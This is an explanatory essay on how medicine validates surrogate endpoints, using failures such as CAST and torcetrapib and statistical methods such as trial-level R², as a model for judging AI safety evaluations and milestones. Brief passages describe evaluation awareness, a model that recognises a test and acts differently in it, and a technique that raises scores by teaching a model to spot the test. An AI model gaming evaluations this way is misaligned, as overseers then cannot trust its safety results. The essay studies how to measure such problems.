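# Surrogate endpoints in medicine as a model for validating AI safety milestones

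## What surrogate endpoints are and what plays their part in AI safety

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a medical trial in place of the result patients care about. A company with a new blood pressure drug, for example, can measure blood pressure after a few months instead of waiting years to count strokes. This works only if the drug's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes. Medical researchers have checked such predictions for decades, and some failed badly.

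AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, also relies on stand-ins. Suppose a funder pays a team to develop a training method that makes a language model less willing to help with cyberattacks, and the model now refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a standard test, as the team promised. Or suppose the funder pays an advocacy group, and five AI companies adopt the safety policy that the group drafted. Each project has reached its milestone, an intermediate result that the funder agreed to count as progress, but the funder still wants to know whether the risk fell. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, has a related worry about capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. It doubts that current methods are mature enough for the role people expect them to play.

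### The medical definitions

The standard US definitions come from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. A clinical outcome describes how a person feels, functions or survives. "Final outcome" is the broader term for a result that matters in itself, in medicine or any other field.

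A biomarker is a characteristic that doctors measure as an indicator of a normal bodily process, a disease or a response to treatment. Examples include blood cholesterol and the size of a tumour on a scan. Doctors use most biomarkers only for purposes such as diagnosing a disease or watching for side effects, where a correlation is enough. A biomarker becomes a surrogate endpoint (a surrogate, for short) when researchers use it to judge a treatment in a trial because they expect it to predict the benefit or harm to patients. "Proxy" is a looser word for any measure that replaces something harder to observe, whether or not anyone has validated it.

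In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming set two requirements for a surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the final outcome, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate must fully capture its net effect on the final outcome. Their example is tumour shrinkage under checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that release the immune system against cancer. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer, which is an individual-level association. But across 24 randomised trials, the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was a modest 0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89. This trial-level association is the one that matters when deciding whether a new drug that shrinks tumours will lengthen lives. Doctors who relied on the individual-level association alone gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular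 heartbeats but tripled the death rate.

### Candidate, reasonably likely, validated

US regulators grade surrogates by the evidence behind them. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) explains that a candidate surrogate is still under evaluation and that a company cannot win approval with it. Researchers proposed one such surrogate for hospital patients who carry antibiotic-resistant bacteria in the gut and so risk a bloodstream infection. A trial that counted those infections would have needed more than 1,000 patients, so the researchers wanted to measure whether a drug cleared the bacteria from the gut instead. The statistician Thomas Fleming described the idea's weaknesses in a talk printed in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). The bacteria also live on the skin,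 and they can remain in the gut at levels too low to detect. It was unclear how long the gut had to stay clear to protect anyone. The drug might also disrupt other gut bacteria and allow a different infection, which the measure would miss.

A surrogate is "reasonably likely" when biology or population data give strong reason to expect that it predicts clinical benefit, but there are too few clinical results to prove it. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists the reduction of amyloid plaques, the protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, as one such surrogate. A reasonably likely surrogate can support accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market on condition that a later trial confirms the benefit.

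A validated surrogate is supported by a clear mechanism and by strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. For example, according to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, many trials with a range of drugs have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure lowers the risk of stroke, so a company can win full approval without counting strokes. Validation usually requires a set of randomised trials. Observational studies can support the case but generally cannot make it alone, according to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016). Exceptions occur when the biomarker is the disease itself or lies directly on its pathway. Regulators accept the absence of hepatitis C virus 12 weeks after treatment largely on observational evidence, because doctors regard it as a cure of the infection.

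A grade applies to a specific use of a measurement. The FDA decides case by case, and it lists tumour response as suitable for accelerated or full approval depending on the disease, the size and duration of the effect, and the other treatments available. It also removes a surrogate from the table when confirmatory trials fail to show the benefit. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate that is valid for one drug may not be valid for another, even in the same class.

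Medicine does not always meet its own standard either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* points out that the FDA's table lists more than 200 surrogates without indicating how strong the evidence for each one is, and that reviews have found that many "validated" surrogates lack sufficient evidence of a link to a clinical outcome. A fair comparison with AI safety has to include medicine's actual practice as well as its textbook rules.

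### Why anyone accepts a substitute

Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45% of new drugs based on surrogate endpoints. The most obvious reason to use them is that they save time. Liver disease from hepatitis C develops over many years, while a blood test for the virus takes weeks. The Institute for Progress (2025), a US policy group, estimates that each additional year of a trial also costs up to hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the company loses a year of exclusive sales.

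A drug's effect on rare events is also hard to detect. Suppose 1% of untreated patients have a stroke in a given year and a drug prevents a quarter of those strokes. With 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo, a year of follow-up yields about 10 strokes in the placebo group and seven or eight in the drug group, a gap that chance could easily produce. Blood pressure can be measured in all 2,000 patients, so every patient provides data on the drug's effect. The direct trial is sometimes unethical too, because doctors cannot leave people with dangerous blood pressure on a placebo for years once good drugs exist.

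All of this applies to AI, and most of it applies more strongly. The most serious harms are also the rarest, and developers replace their models quickly, so a study that waits for harms to accumulate may finish after people have stopped using the model it tested.

### The correspondence with AI safety

The parts of a drug trial have different counterparts in AI safety depending on whether the intervention is a technique that changes a model or a policy that changes what a developer does.

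| In a drug trial | For a safety technique | For a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A training method or safeguard | A law, standard or company commitment |
| Patient | A model | A developer |
| Trial | A release with the technique, set against one without it | Adoption by some developers and not by others |
| Surrogate | An evaluation score | A milestone, such as the number of adopters |
| Final outcome | Harm from the model in use | Harm from the developers' models |

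The match between medicine and AI safety is loose, especially in the row for trials. Many randomised comparisons established blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint. In AI, only a few companies build the most capable models, and each new release differs from the last in dozens of ways, with no untreated group for comparison. A million conversations with one model add little, because they are like repeated readings from a single patient. There are even fewer comparisons to learn from for policies.

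Surrogates are also less well defined in AI safety than in medicine, where a millimetre of mercury is the same unit in every clinic. AI evaluations turn an abstract idea such as "safety" into a set of prompts and then turn the model's answers into a number, a structure that the review *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Only 38% of the benchmarks in the review ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Unlike a blood sample, an AI model may also recognise a test and act differently in it, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

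More careful measurement cannot fill the gap in the table's bottom row, because the gravest outcome that AI safety work is meant to prevent has not happened. Medical researchers, by contrast, can validate surrogates for death because people die, both in trials and outside them, and those deaths are recorded.

### Three kinds of final outcome

"Harm" in the table covers events that differ greatly in how often they happen and how easy they are to observe, so it helps to distinguish three of them.

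A model misbehaves in deployment when it does something its developer meant it not to do while people are using it, such as deceiving a user or helping with a crime. Developers can look for such cases in their own records and count them. Much misbehaviour hurts nobody, so it is a final outcome only for someone who wants to know whether an evaluation predicts behaviour, and is still a proxy for someone concerned with injury. It is roughly like what medical regulators call an intermediate clinical endpoint, such as how much exercise a heart failure patient can tolerate. Tolerating more exercise benefits the patient, but regulators may still want to know about deaths.

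Real harm means that people lose money, health, liberty or their lives because of what an AI system did. This does happen, and *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions medical misinformation, false legal references and unhealthy emotional reliance on chatbots. Such harm is much harder to count than misbehaviour, because it happens out of the developer's sight and usually has other causes too.

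Catastrophe means an event on the scale of mass death, or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. No such catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can measure whether anything correlates with one.

Anyone validating an AI safety proxy therefore faces a trade-off. Evidence is most plentiful for misbehaviour, the outcome furthest from what the funder fears, and there is none for catastrophe. Fleming described a similar problem in medicine in his Institute of Medicine talk: "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". His example was colon cancer, where recurrence predicts survival well but comes so shortly before death that measuring it saves only a little time.

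### Who has made the comparison

The 2022 essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compared safety research on weaker AI systems to studying human medicine using only lab mice. That analogy is about whether results from one kind of subject apply to another, which is a different problem from whether a surrogate endpoint predicts the outcome it stands in for.

Weidinger and colleagues model their proposal on drug testing, which has staged trials before approval and databases afterwards where doctors and patients report side effects. Such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, mainly in males aged 12 to 17, and led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for that group. For AI, they propose that developers compare pre-release test results with post-release monitoring data and correct the tests accordingly. That comparison would provide data for validating a surrogate,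 but they do not report having carried it out. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) adapts the idea of surrogate outcomes more directly, along with the phases of a clinical trial, for language models that give medical help.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, draws two lessons from medicine for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. First, a trial supports a claim only in proportion to its statistical power, so a clean red-team result is good evidence about common harms but poor evidence about rare ones. Second, a proxy must predict the final outcome in the population where people will rely on it. On this second point, Kaur reports that prompts from two widely used safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries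 came from ordinary use, so the gap may be smaller for queries from deliberate attackers, who pose the worst risks.

However, Kaur's version of the rule is weaker than the one DeMets and colleagues apply, because it only requires a test to predict the outcome, which is the individual-level half of the rule. A test could rank models correctly by how dangerous they are and still mislead about whether a particular safety technique made a model less dangerous.

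The Surrogate Science Project, which promotes the study of surrogates across many fields, insists on this point and describes surrogacy as a matter of causation and not correlation. It names three surrogacy problems in AI:

- the use of one language model to grade another in place of human judges;
- the use of "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, to try out safety methods;
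- the reliance on a model's written reasoning as a guide to its internal computation.

These problems are well chosen, but naming them does not show how far any of the three proxies can be trusted. The proxies also differ in what they replace. A model organism replaces the patient, as a lab mouse does, while a grading model replaces the measuring instrument.

The closest application of the medical method to AI comes from Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* treats each change to an AI product as a trial, with one effect on an offline evaluation and another on what users then do. Developers usually validate an evaluation by checking that its grades agree with human grades, or that it ranks whole models as people would. Schultzberg shows that neither check settles the practical question of whether a change that raises the score will also improve the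 outcome.

Schultzberg, for example, took 183 experiments in which a website had tested rival headlines on its readers, and had a language model rate how clearly each headline conveyed what the article offered. The ratings were precise, but effects on the ratings accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in effects on clicks (a trial-level R² of 0.023). The weak link is not very surprising, since clarity and clicks are different things. The outcome was also commercial and unrelated to safety, but the same calculation would work for harm if somebody measured harm before and after enough changes to a model.

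## How a treatment can improve the surrogate and raise mortality

A developer who relied on Schultzberg's headline ratings, which hardly predicted clicks, would mostly have wasted effort. Relying on some medical surrogates did much more damage, because a drug can improve the surrogate and still kill patients through effects that the surrogate doesn't reflect. Judging a proxy therefore starts with tracing every route by which the intervention could affect the final outcome.

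### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. These beats often cause no symptoms, but survivors who have them are more likely to die suddenly. The beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that stops the heart from pumping. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats well, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths. More than a quarter of a million Americans a year received the two drugs, according to Fleming and Powers (2012) in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*.

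According to the registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, long-term treatment in earlier trials had reduced deaths only with beta-blockers, which have many effects besides steadying the heart's rhythm. No other rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit. However, most of the trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra heartbeats, so someone who believed in the drugs could still discount the results.

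The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first ran a pilot study comparing four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. It showed that doctors could recruit patients and adjust their doses, but it was too small to measure any effect on deaths. At the death rates the full trial later found, over ten months a group of 100 patients would have had about eight deaths on the drugs and three or four on placebo.

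The full trial, CAST, began in June 1987 at 27 centres. During an initial run-in stage, doctors gave patients one of three drugs, adjusted the dose and recorded their heartbeats to see whether the drug was working. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 (75%), and only those patients went on to the randomised comparison with a placebo.

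The run-in favored the drugs because the surrogate had already improved in every patient who entered the comparison. A bad result therefore couldn't be explained by the drugs failing to suppress the beats. The run-in may also have hidden some harm, because patients who died or got worse during it never entered the comparison.

The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The overall death rate was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs, and the rate of death from arrhythmia was 3.6 times as high, though many accounts describe the increase as a tripling. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so a doctor would have had little warning. A sudden death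 in a patient already at risk of one would not have seemed to be caused by the drug.

A second trial, CAST-II, tested the third drug, moricizine, in sicker patients and used a placebo group during the run-in as well. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks on moricizine, and the investigators stopped that trial too. This supports the suspicion that the original run-in hid early deaths, though the drug and the patients were different.

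The drugs probably caused deaths through the same action that made them useful. Flecainide slows the electrical signal through the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, this slowing can let the signal circle back and re-excite tissue it has already crossed, which starts a new and sometimes fatal arrhythmia. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, point out that nearly 80% of CAST's patients enrolled within 30 days of a heart attack and that more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. CAST's result applies to the drugs it tested in patients like those it enrolled, and Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have since extended it too widely, to people with quite different heart conditions. They acknowledge that the newer evidence in flecainide's favour is mostly observational, but the drug remains a standard treatment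 for atrial fibrillation in people without structural heart disease.

### Who chose the surrogate

The usual lesson of CAST is that doctors should have waited for a randomised trial instead of trusting a plausible mechanism. But the philosopher Bennett Holman puts much of the blame on the companies that sold the drugs. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarises his account.

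Experts disagreed about the extra beats. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that they lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. The FDA and the drug companies then organised a conference to decide whether trials for approval had to measure deaths or could measure suppression of the beats instead. According to Holman, the cardiologist in charge set the agenda with company support, most speakers favoured the surrogate, and critics who asked for a discussion of the theory did not get one. The FDA accepted the surrogate, although several of its members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee a benefit.

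The companies' marketing then made the theory look more settled than it was. The companies published the same study in several journals, sometimes obstructed publication of contrary results, and hired sympathetic researchers to teach seminars for doctors. They also ran "seeding trials", which let selected cardiologists try the drugs before launch.

Leefmann assumes that Holman's history is correct without testing it, so this is one scholar's reconstruction. Holman's history is compatible with the usual lesson, since faulty reasoning and commercial pressure can work together. But if the doubts already existed and a process run by interested parties set them aside, better reasoning by individual doctors would not have been a sufficient remedy.

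### Cholesterol, blood sugar and cancer growth

People with high levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have less heart disease. *Illuminating HDL* (Rader, 2007) describes people in Japan who have extremely high HDL because they lack CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. This genetic trait suggested that blocking CETP could raise HDL, and the drug torcetrapib blocks it. Torcetrapib's main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled about 15,000 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them first took a statin to bring their LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, below a target. The investigators then randomly assigned them to add either torcetrapib or a placebo.

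Torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by a further 25%. Both changes should have helped, but major cardiovascular events rose by 25% and the rate of death from any cause by 58% (confidence interval 14% to 119%). The investigators stopped the trial after a median of 550 days.

The drug also raised blood pressure and aldosterone, a hormone that can damage blood vessels. Rader thinks these side effects, which other CETP inhibitors do not share, probably contributed to the cardiovascular deaths. They do not explain why deaths from other causes doubled, mainly through cancer (24 against 14) and infection (9 against none). The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose most had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. That comparison was not randomised, so it weakens the blood pressure explanation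 but does not rule it out, and the cause remained unsettled.

Among the patients on torcetrapib, those whose HDL rose most had fewer cardiovascular events. A researcher who looked only at treated patients would have concluded that the surrogate was working, even though the drug was raising the death rate in the trial. According to Fleming and Powers, the mistake arose because trials of statins had supported cholesterol as a surrogate, and developers then relied on it for a new class of drug with different side effects.

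Intensive treatment of diabetes is a less certain case. Doctors measure average blood sugar by HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached. Among people with type 2 diabetes, each extra percentage point is associated with a 12–14% higher risk of death. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (ACCORD Study Group, 2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned 10,251 high-risk patients to an HbA1c target either below 6.0% or between 7.0% and 7.9%. Doctors could combine whatever drugs they needed. HbA1c reached 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. If the correlation had been causal, deaths should have fallen by about an eighth. Instead, 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, or one extra death for every 95 patients treated for three and a half years.

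The intensive treatment seemed to prevent some non-fatal heart attacks, which were rarer in the intensive group (3.6% against 4.6%), but deaths from cardiovascular causes were more common (2.6% against 1.8%). The trial's main measure combined these events with non-fatal strokes and did not differ significantly between the groups, so the combined figure alone would not have shown the increase in deaths.

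Nobody found out why more patients died in the intensive group. Doctors changed that group's drugs more than twice as often as the other group's, and its patients gained more weight and needed medical help for low blood sugar three times as often. But the committee that reviewed the deaths classed only one death in each group as probably related to low blood sugar, and further analyses of weight and individual drugs did not explain the difference in mortality.

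The increase may have been due to chance, as the statistician John Lachin argued in remarks described by Diabetes on the Net. Its confidence interval ran from 1% to 46%. A similar trial, ADVANCE, also brought patients down to 6.4% but had slightly fewer deaths in its intensive group, according to *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* found that the ACCORD patients' original treatment had made no overall difference to death from any cause after about nine years, but that cardiovascular deaths were still 20% higher in the intensive group. So ACCORD is weaker evidence of harm than CAST. If the harm was real, ADVANCE suggests that it came from how doctors lowered blood sugar or which patients they chose, rather than from the level itself.

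In cancer trials, a common surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer worsens or the patient dies. The BELLINI trial measured it in 291 people whose multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, had returned or resisted treatment. All received two standard drugs. Two-thirds also received venetoclax, and the rest received a placebo. The ASCO Post's *Venetoclax Added to Bortezomib Plus Dexamethasone in Relapsed or Refractory Multiple Myeloma* gives the first results. Median progression-free survival was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 months without it, but 21% of the venetoclax patients had died, compared with 11% of the others. Infections were about equally common in the two groups, but eight patients on venetoclax died of them and none on placebo.

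Progression-free survival counts deaths, so it should have had some protection against this kind of error. But far more patients got worse than died, so the delays in progression outweighed the extra deaths in the total. In March 2019 the FDA barred new patients from the trial.

Longer follow-up weakened the evidence of harm. Kumar, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone*, report a death rate 19% higher with venetoclax after nearly four years, with a confidence interval from 20% lower to 77% higher. The trial therefore cannot show whether the drug raises or lowers mortality in the long run. Venetoclax doubled progression-free survival without a visible gain in overall survival, and Kumar and colleagues advise against general use in these patients.

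Something similar happened with the PI3K inhibitors, a class of blood cancer drugs. The FDA approved them on tumour response or progression-free survival, but six later randomised trials raised concerns about overall survival, according to AJMC's *PI3K Inhibitors Face Challenges in Hematologic Malignancies*. One of the drugs, umbralisib, left the market in 2022 after a growing survival imbalance between the arms of its trial, as CancerNetwork's *FDA's ODAC Casts Unanimous Vote for Randomized Data* reports. The FDA also questioned whether the companies had chosen the right doses. Dose can affect both benefit and harm, and *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that patients may gain nothing if the risk of a fatal side effect rises in step with the benefit measured by the surrogate.

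### The surrogate paradox and its three causes

These cases are examples, or possible examples, of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment worsens the outcome. *Criteria for surrogate end points*, which defined the term, showed that the paradox can occur even when a surrogate satisfies several formal statistical criteria. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele later identified three causes, which are summarised in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023).

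An invented example shows how each one works. Suppose that 80% of untreated heart patients have an arrhythmia and that a drug cuts this to 20%. The risk of death is 5% for patients with the arrhythmia and 2% for those without it. Without the drug, the death rate is 80% of 5% plus 20% of 2%, or 4.4%. If the arrhythmia causes the extra risk and the drug affects mortality in no other way, the drug should lower the death rate to 20% of 5% plus 80% of 2%, or 2.6%.

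One cause is a harmful direct effect, meaning an effect on the outcome that does not pass through the surrogate. Suppose the drug also adds 4 percentage points to every patient's risk of death. The death rate would then be 6.6%, which is 50% higher than with no treatment. The arrhythmia figures would be just as good as before, and patients whose arrhythmia disappeared would still do better than those whose arrhythmia persisted. CAST and torcetrapib are probably both examples of this.

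Another cause is confounding, where something else produces both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose scars in the heart muscle cause both the arrhythmia and the deaths, and the arrhythmia itself is harmless. The drug would then suppress a symptom and leave the death rate at 4.4%. If suppressing the arrhythmia also raised the risk of death by one percentage point in the 60% of patients whose rhythm changed, the overall rate would rise to 5.0%.

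Fleming and Powers give an example of a misleading correlation. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to infect their babies, because having more virus in the blood both lowers the cell count and makes transmission more likely. A drug that raised the cell count late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would not protect the baby.

Fleming and Powers also describe a trial in 1,233 patients with kidney failure, where the surrogate was haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. Overall, each 10-point increase in haematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. But patients who received a high dose of the drug that raises haematocrit had a 30% higher rate of death or heart attack than those on the standard dose. Healthier patients may reach a higher haematocrit on any dose, which would explain the correlation.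 Fleming and Powers attribute the harm at least partly to blood clots, a direct effect of the drug, and both explanations can apply to the same trial.

The paradox can also arise when the treatment changes the surrogate in patients other than those for whom it matters. Suppose the arrhythmia is deadly in 200 of the 1,000 patients in the invented example. Before treatment, 80 of these 200 have it and face a 32% risk of death. Another 720 patients have a harmless form and face a 2% risk, the same as patients without the arrhythmia. Without treatment, about 44 patients die, as before, and the average risk among patients with the arrhythmia is still 5%. Suppose the drug then clears the harmless form from 660 patients and provokes the deadly form in 60 more. The number of patients with an arrhythmia falls from 800 to 200, as in the original example, but deaths rise from 44 to 62.

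This cause is the hardest to detect, because each patient takes either the drug or the placebo, so nobody can observe the drug's effect on an individual. It is unlikely in CAST, because the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in every randomised patient during the run-in. Comparing groups of patients gives some indication. In BELLINI, patients whose cancer cells carried a particular chromosome change seemed to have a better balance of benefit and risk than the rest. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues propose calculating the risk of the paradox separately for different kinds of patient, because a surrogate that was safe in past trials may mislead in a new population.

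### What to ask of any proxy

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns VanderWeele's three causes into questions and suggests that an assessor who can answer "probably not" to each may trust the surrogate more. Answering them takes judgement, and Fleming and Powers think researchers rarely understand a disease and a drug well enough to judge with confidence. They put more weight on the trial-level association. Still, the questions take little effort to ask and can expose a bad proxy early. The drug failures suggest several more questions, nearly all of which apply equally to an evaluation score or a policy milestone.

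1. What else does the intervention change? An assessor should list its effects before looking at the proxy, including effects that nobody intended. A safety technique might raise a test score by teaching a model to recognise the test.

2. Could something else produce both a good score and a good outcome? Companies that adopt a safety policy may already be the careful ones, in which case persuading a careless company to adopt it might change little.

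3. Does the intervention move the proxy in the cases that matter? A model might learn to refuse clumsy requests for help with a cyberattack, which would have come to nothing, and still help skilled attackers.

4. Does the proxy cover all the main routes to the outcome? Fleming and Powers describe two whooping cough vaccines, one of which produced weaker responses on two leading antibody measures but prevented 85% of cases, against 58% for the other. It probably worked better because it also triggered immune responses that those measures did not include. A proxy can miss a benefit entirely, too. In a rare immune disorder, a drug cut serious infections by 70% with no detectable effect on the patients' ability to kill bacteria, which researchers had considered using as the surrogate.

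5. How large, how early and how lasting must the change be? One clot-dissolving drug opened more arteries than its rival at 60 and 90 minutes after treatment, yet a trial in 15,000 patients found no advantage in survival. When researchers went back to the earlier data, they saw that it had opened fewer arteries at 30 minutes.

6. What does it take to move the proxy? The ACCORD patients reached a lower HbA1c through more drugs and more frequent changes of dose, and any of these might have caused harm.

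7. Does the supporting evidence come from the same kind of intervention? Evidence from statins did not carry over to torcetrapib.

8. Could the study have detected serious harm? The smaller, shorter trials that surrogates allow also collect less information about safety, as Fleming and Powers warn.

9. Who chose the proxy, and who gains if others accept it? An assessor should look for the experts who objected and find out whether anyone answered them.

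## Testing a surrogate against outcomes across many trials

Fleming and Powers doubted that researchers often understand how a drug works well enough to justify a surrogate on that basis. Statisticians have therefore looked for a test based on data. They first tried using a single trial, but validation now requires many because of problems with that approach.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition. A surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the final outcome. Checking this directly would take a large number of trials, so researchers use four criteria, which Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write in terms of the treatment Z, the surrogate S and the final outcome T:

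1. The treatment changes the surrogate (S depends on Z).
2. The treatment changes the final outcome (T depends on Z).
3. The surrogate predicts the final outcome (T depends on S).
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome. In symbols, f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), where f is the probability distribution.

The fourth criterion contains the main idea. If the invented heart drug only suppresses an arrhythmia, the risk of death is 5% for patients with an arrhythmia and 2% for patients without one, whether or not they take the drug, so the criterion holds. If the drug also adds 4 percentage points to the risk of everyone who takes it, patients with an arrhythmia have a 9% risk on the drug and a 5% risk off it. Predicting a patient's risk then requires knowing whether they took the drug as well as their heart rhythm, so the surrogate fails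 the criterion.

The criteria are hard to use in practice because the second requires a clear effect on the final outcome, and a trial that has shown one no longer needs a surrogate. Buyse and colleagues give an example from two large trials of adding the drug adriamycin to chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer. Patients who received it went about 26% longer before their cancer progressed (P = 0.013) and lived about 16% longer (P = 0.079). The survival result just misses the usual threshold for significance, so time to progression does not meet the criteria for a surrogate, even though it had a correlation of 0.94 with survival time among patients.

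The fourth criterion has the opposite bias. Researchers check it by adjusting for the surrogate and testing whether the treatment still has an effect, and a small trial will often show no remaining effect because it has too few patients to detect one.

The adjustment can also mislead, because it undoes the randomisation. Patients who still have an arrhythmia on an effective drug may be the most seriously ill, while those who have one on a placebo probably include milder cases. *Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) examines principal stratification, which avoids this problem by grouping patients by the surrogate values they would have both with and without the treatment. Nobody can observe both values in the same patient, so an estimate from one trial usually depends on strong assumptions that can't be checked against the data. Estimation is easier when, for example, the surrogate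 is a substance that appears in the blood only after a patient takes the drug, because every patient would then have the same value on placebo.

### The proportion explained

In 1992 Laurence Freedman and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail test with an estimate of how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

PE = 1 − βₛ / β

Here β is the treatment's effect on the final outcome and βₛ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If a drug's estimated effect is ten added weeks of life without the adjustment and two with it, the surrogate explains 80% of the effect.

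Real data rarely give such a clear result. In the ovarian trials β was 0.149 on a logarithmic scale and βₛ was −0.051, so the proportion explained was 134%. Buyse and colleagues also analysed a trial of interferon in people with macular degeneration, using vision at six months as the surrogate for vision at one year. They estimated the proportion explained at 61%, with a confidence interval from −19% to 141%. The measure is unstable because it divides by β, which is small or poorly known in the trials where people most want a surrogate.

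Buyse and Molenberghs proposed a substitute in 1998. They divided the treatment's effect on the outcome by its effect on the surrogate, called this ratio the relative effect, and reported the individual-level association separately. In the ovarian trials the relative effect was 0.149 / 0.228, or 0.65. This estimate is steadier, but using it to predict the next drug's benefit requires assuming that the same ratio applies to that drug, and a single trial gives no evidence about whether it does.

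### The two-stage method

Buyse and colleagues' solution was to treat each trial as one data point. The first stage estimates two effects within every trial i, where Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest:

S = mᵢ + αᵢZ + error

T = nᵢ + βᵢZ + error

The numbers mᵢ and nᵢ are the average results without the treatment, αᵢ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate and βᵢ is its effect on the final outcome. The second stage fits a line through the pairs of effects:

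βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that this line accounts for. It ranges from 0, where the effect on the surrogate does not help predict the effect on the outcome, to 1, where it predicts that effect exactly. A fuller version adds mᵢ to the second stage, and analysts often give larger trials more weight. A separate individual-level R², calculated from the first-stage errors, is the squared correlation between S and T among patients after removing the effects of trial and treatment.

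With this method, no single trial has to show a significant effect on the surrogate or the outcome. Differences between the trials also help, because a relationship that holds across different patients and treatment schedules is more likely to hold in a new trial.

The method needs many trials, but the ovarian data came from only four, so Buyse and colleagues counted each hospital in the two large trials as a unit. This gave them 50 units and a trial-level R² of 0.94. Many of these hospitals had at most a few dozen patients. If the healthier patients in a hospital happened to receive the extra drug, both progression and survival would look better there, so the trial-level figure can partly reflect the individual-level association. A random-effects model, which estimates the two levels together, gave a similar R² of 0.95 but with a standard error of 0.098 instead of 0.017. Progression looks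 like a good surrogate, but using it would not save much time, because most patients died within a year of progression.

The eye trial gave a trial-level R² of 0.69 across 36 hospitals and an individual-level R² of 0.48. Buyse and colleagues judged both too low, even though the surrogate was the same eye test as the final outcome, given six months earlier.

How strong a surrogate appears can depend on the unit of analysis. *The meta-analytic framework for the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) examined five schizophrenia trials in which a detailed symptom scale was the surrogate for the doctor's overall impression of the patient. R² was 0.96 with the trial as the unit, but about 0.59 with the 176 individual investigators as units. Molenberghs and colleagues distrusted the higher figure because it came from a line fitted to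 five points. The lower figure also has a weakness, since some investigators treated only two patients.

### Two surrogates in breast cancer

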